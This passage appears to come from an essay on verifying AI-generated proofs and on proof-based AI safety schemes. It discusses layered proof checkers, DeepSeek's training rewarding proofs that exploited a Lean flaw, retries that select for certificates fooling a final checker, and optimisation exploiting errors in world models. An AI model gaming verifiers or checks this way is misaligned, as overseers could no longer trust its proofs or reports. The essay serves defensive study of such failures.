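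Relying on a single check is unsafe because any of them can miss a bad proof. Rerunning the kernel guards against other tricks, such as proofs that tamper with the session around them, even though it looks useless in this table. It gives more protection if the second kernel is a separate program written by different people. The axiom list can also fail: in one later version of Lean, the command that prints it reported no axioms for a certain kind of unfinished proof, although Lean did raise an error elsewhere.

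None of the four checks detects contradictory assumptions, because the fault lies in the reference statement. *ProofGate*, a 2026 audit of published proofs from recent provers, therefore also tests the statement. Its program inspects axioms, looks for banned commands and counterexamples, and scores how well the formal statement matches the original problem.

Recent systems include some of these defences. Cao and colleagues' program writes the theorem statement itself and audits the axioms, as we saw in the previous section. *Magenta* (2026), a pipeline for mathematical proofs, also fixes the target theorem and runs SafeVerify on the result. Magenta counts an attempt that changes the target as a coding failure, along with syntax errors and timeouts.

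### Should the final checker stay out of the loop?

A user who replied to Rute warned that any model trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any flaw it finds, and that the next flaw may get past the axiom check. He advised laboratories to use the safest available checking during training, even though it slows training down, so that the model doesn't learn bad habits.

But if training uses every available checker, the model's proofs will tend to exploit whatever flaws the checkers share. A laboratory can meet both aims by training with a strong checker and keeping a different one for the end. Suppose the final checker would wrongly accept one in 1,000 of the bad candidates that had fooled the first. If an engineer submits one such candidate, the chance of a false acceptance is one in 1,000. If the engineer sends back each rejected certificate for another attempt, the chance over 1,000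 such candidates is again 63%. Retrying in this way selects for certificates that fool the final checker, even though nobody trained on its verdicts. A log of how many certificates it has rejected would show how much protection is left.

Cao and colleagues use the solvers and Lean to guide the search and also to make the final check, so no checker is kept out of the search. The risk is smaller than in DeepSeek's case, because the feedback only affects later proposals for the same system and doesn't retrain the model. Anyone who wants more assurance can recheck the finished certificate with a tool that wasn't used to find it. For polynomial obligations, the recheck could be an exact sum-of-squares proof.

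### Proofs about much more capable systems

Some researchers want to extend this division of labour to AI systems in general. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people should run powerful AI systems only if they come with a proof that they meet a safety specification. AI systems would do the hard work of finding the proofs, and a short program would check each one. Necula's proof-carrying code works the same way, but here the sender would be far more capable than in his scheme.

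*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes the three parts of such a scheme. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. A barrier certificate is a very small example, in which the vector field f is the world model, the unsafe set defines the specification, and the proof rule and checker serve as the verifier.

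Tests become less informative when a developer selects or trains systems to pass them, since the surviving systems may have weaknesses that the tests don't cover. The conclusion of a valid proof is true if its premises are true, however many attempts the prover made and whatever it was trained to do. Searching for a proof that passes a sound verifier can therefore produce a false conclusion only if a premise is false.

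Recent progress in mathematics also makes the proof-writing half look more realistic than it did in 2023. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic has announced a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody is going to read all of it, so trust in the proof has to come from the checker and from the statement of the theorem, which fits on one line and which mathematicians agree on.

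Critics doubt that safety claims about the world can ever be formally proved. Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as its model of that world is accurate. The dangers that worry people most, such as an AI system helping to design a pathogen, involve human bodies and societies, which nobody can model precisely. Even a good model would need detailed data about the current state of the world, which nobody has. He doesn't expect AI to remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

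Search makes this objection more serious. Suppose a capable system looks for a plan that is provably safe in an imperfect world model. Some of the plans that pass will be safe in reality, and others will pass only because the model is wrong about them. If the second kind is easier to find or earns more reward, optimisation will favour it, just as DeepSeek's training rewarded proofs that used the flaw in Lean. An error in a part of the model that ordinary use would never reach may then decide the outcome.

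Supporters can reply that a world model can be imprecise as long as it includes everything that might happen, with enough room for error. As with the model error ε, a proof that covers every possibility within the stated limits leaves the search nothing to exploit, provided that reality stays within them. This works best for narrow tasks with clear physical limits, such as docking a spacecraft, or for software, where the "world" is a processor that people designed. It is much less convincing for a system that talks to millions of people, because limits wide enough to cover everything that might happen would include some harmful outcome for almost any action, and the verifier would approve almost nothing.

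That reply concedes much of Dickson's point, but the proposal to demand proofs where someone can defend the limits, and to restrict what unproven systems may do elsewhere, is still useful. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many of the important cases have limits that someone can defend.

Results so far come from easier problems. Dalrymple launched a programme on these ideas at ARIA, a British public research funder, and one of its Mathematics for Safe AI grants partly supported Komendantskaya's work on proof-carrying code for neural networks. In 2025 she reported that Vehicle, the specification language mentioned earlier, connected to one network verifier and one proof assistant, but did not yet include the certified proof checker that her colleagues had built for that verifier. Newer verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees, which a realistic world model would need, did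 not yet produce proofs that a second program could check. Cao and colleagues verified certificates for systems that were already described by a few equations. These results show that untrusted learned systems can write useful proofs about explicit models, which Dickson did not really dispute.

Writing correct specifications has proved difficult even in mathematics. Rute lists false or vacuous statements in four Lean benchmarks and says that such errors turn up every time someone releases a new benchmark. Experts wrote many of these statements, and the problems had known answers. A specification of "no serious harm" would have neither expert authors nor known answers.

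Capable provers can also help find mistakes in specifications. Rute suggests using them to look for statements that are false or whose assumptions contradict each other. Before trusting a proof that a system is safe, engineers could ask the same prover to derive a contradiction from the specification, or to prove that the system is unsafe. If it succeeds, they have found a mistake with little effort. If it fails, that is some evidence that the specification is at least consistent, and the evidence gets stronger as provers improve. Neither result shows whether the specification leaves out a harm that nobody thought of.
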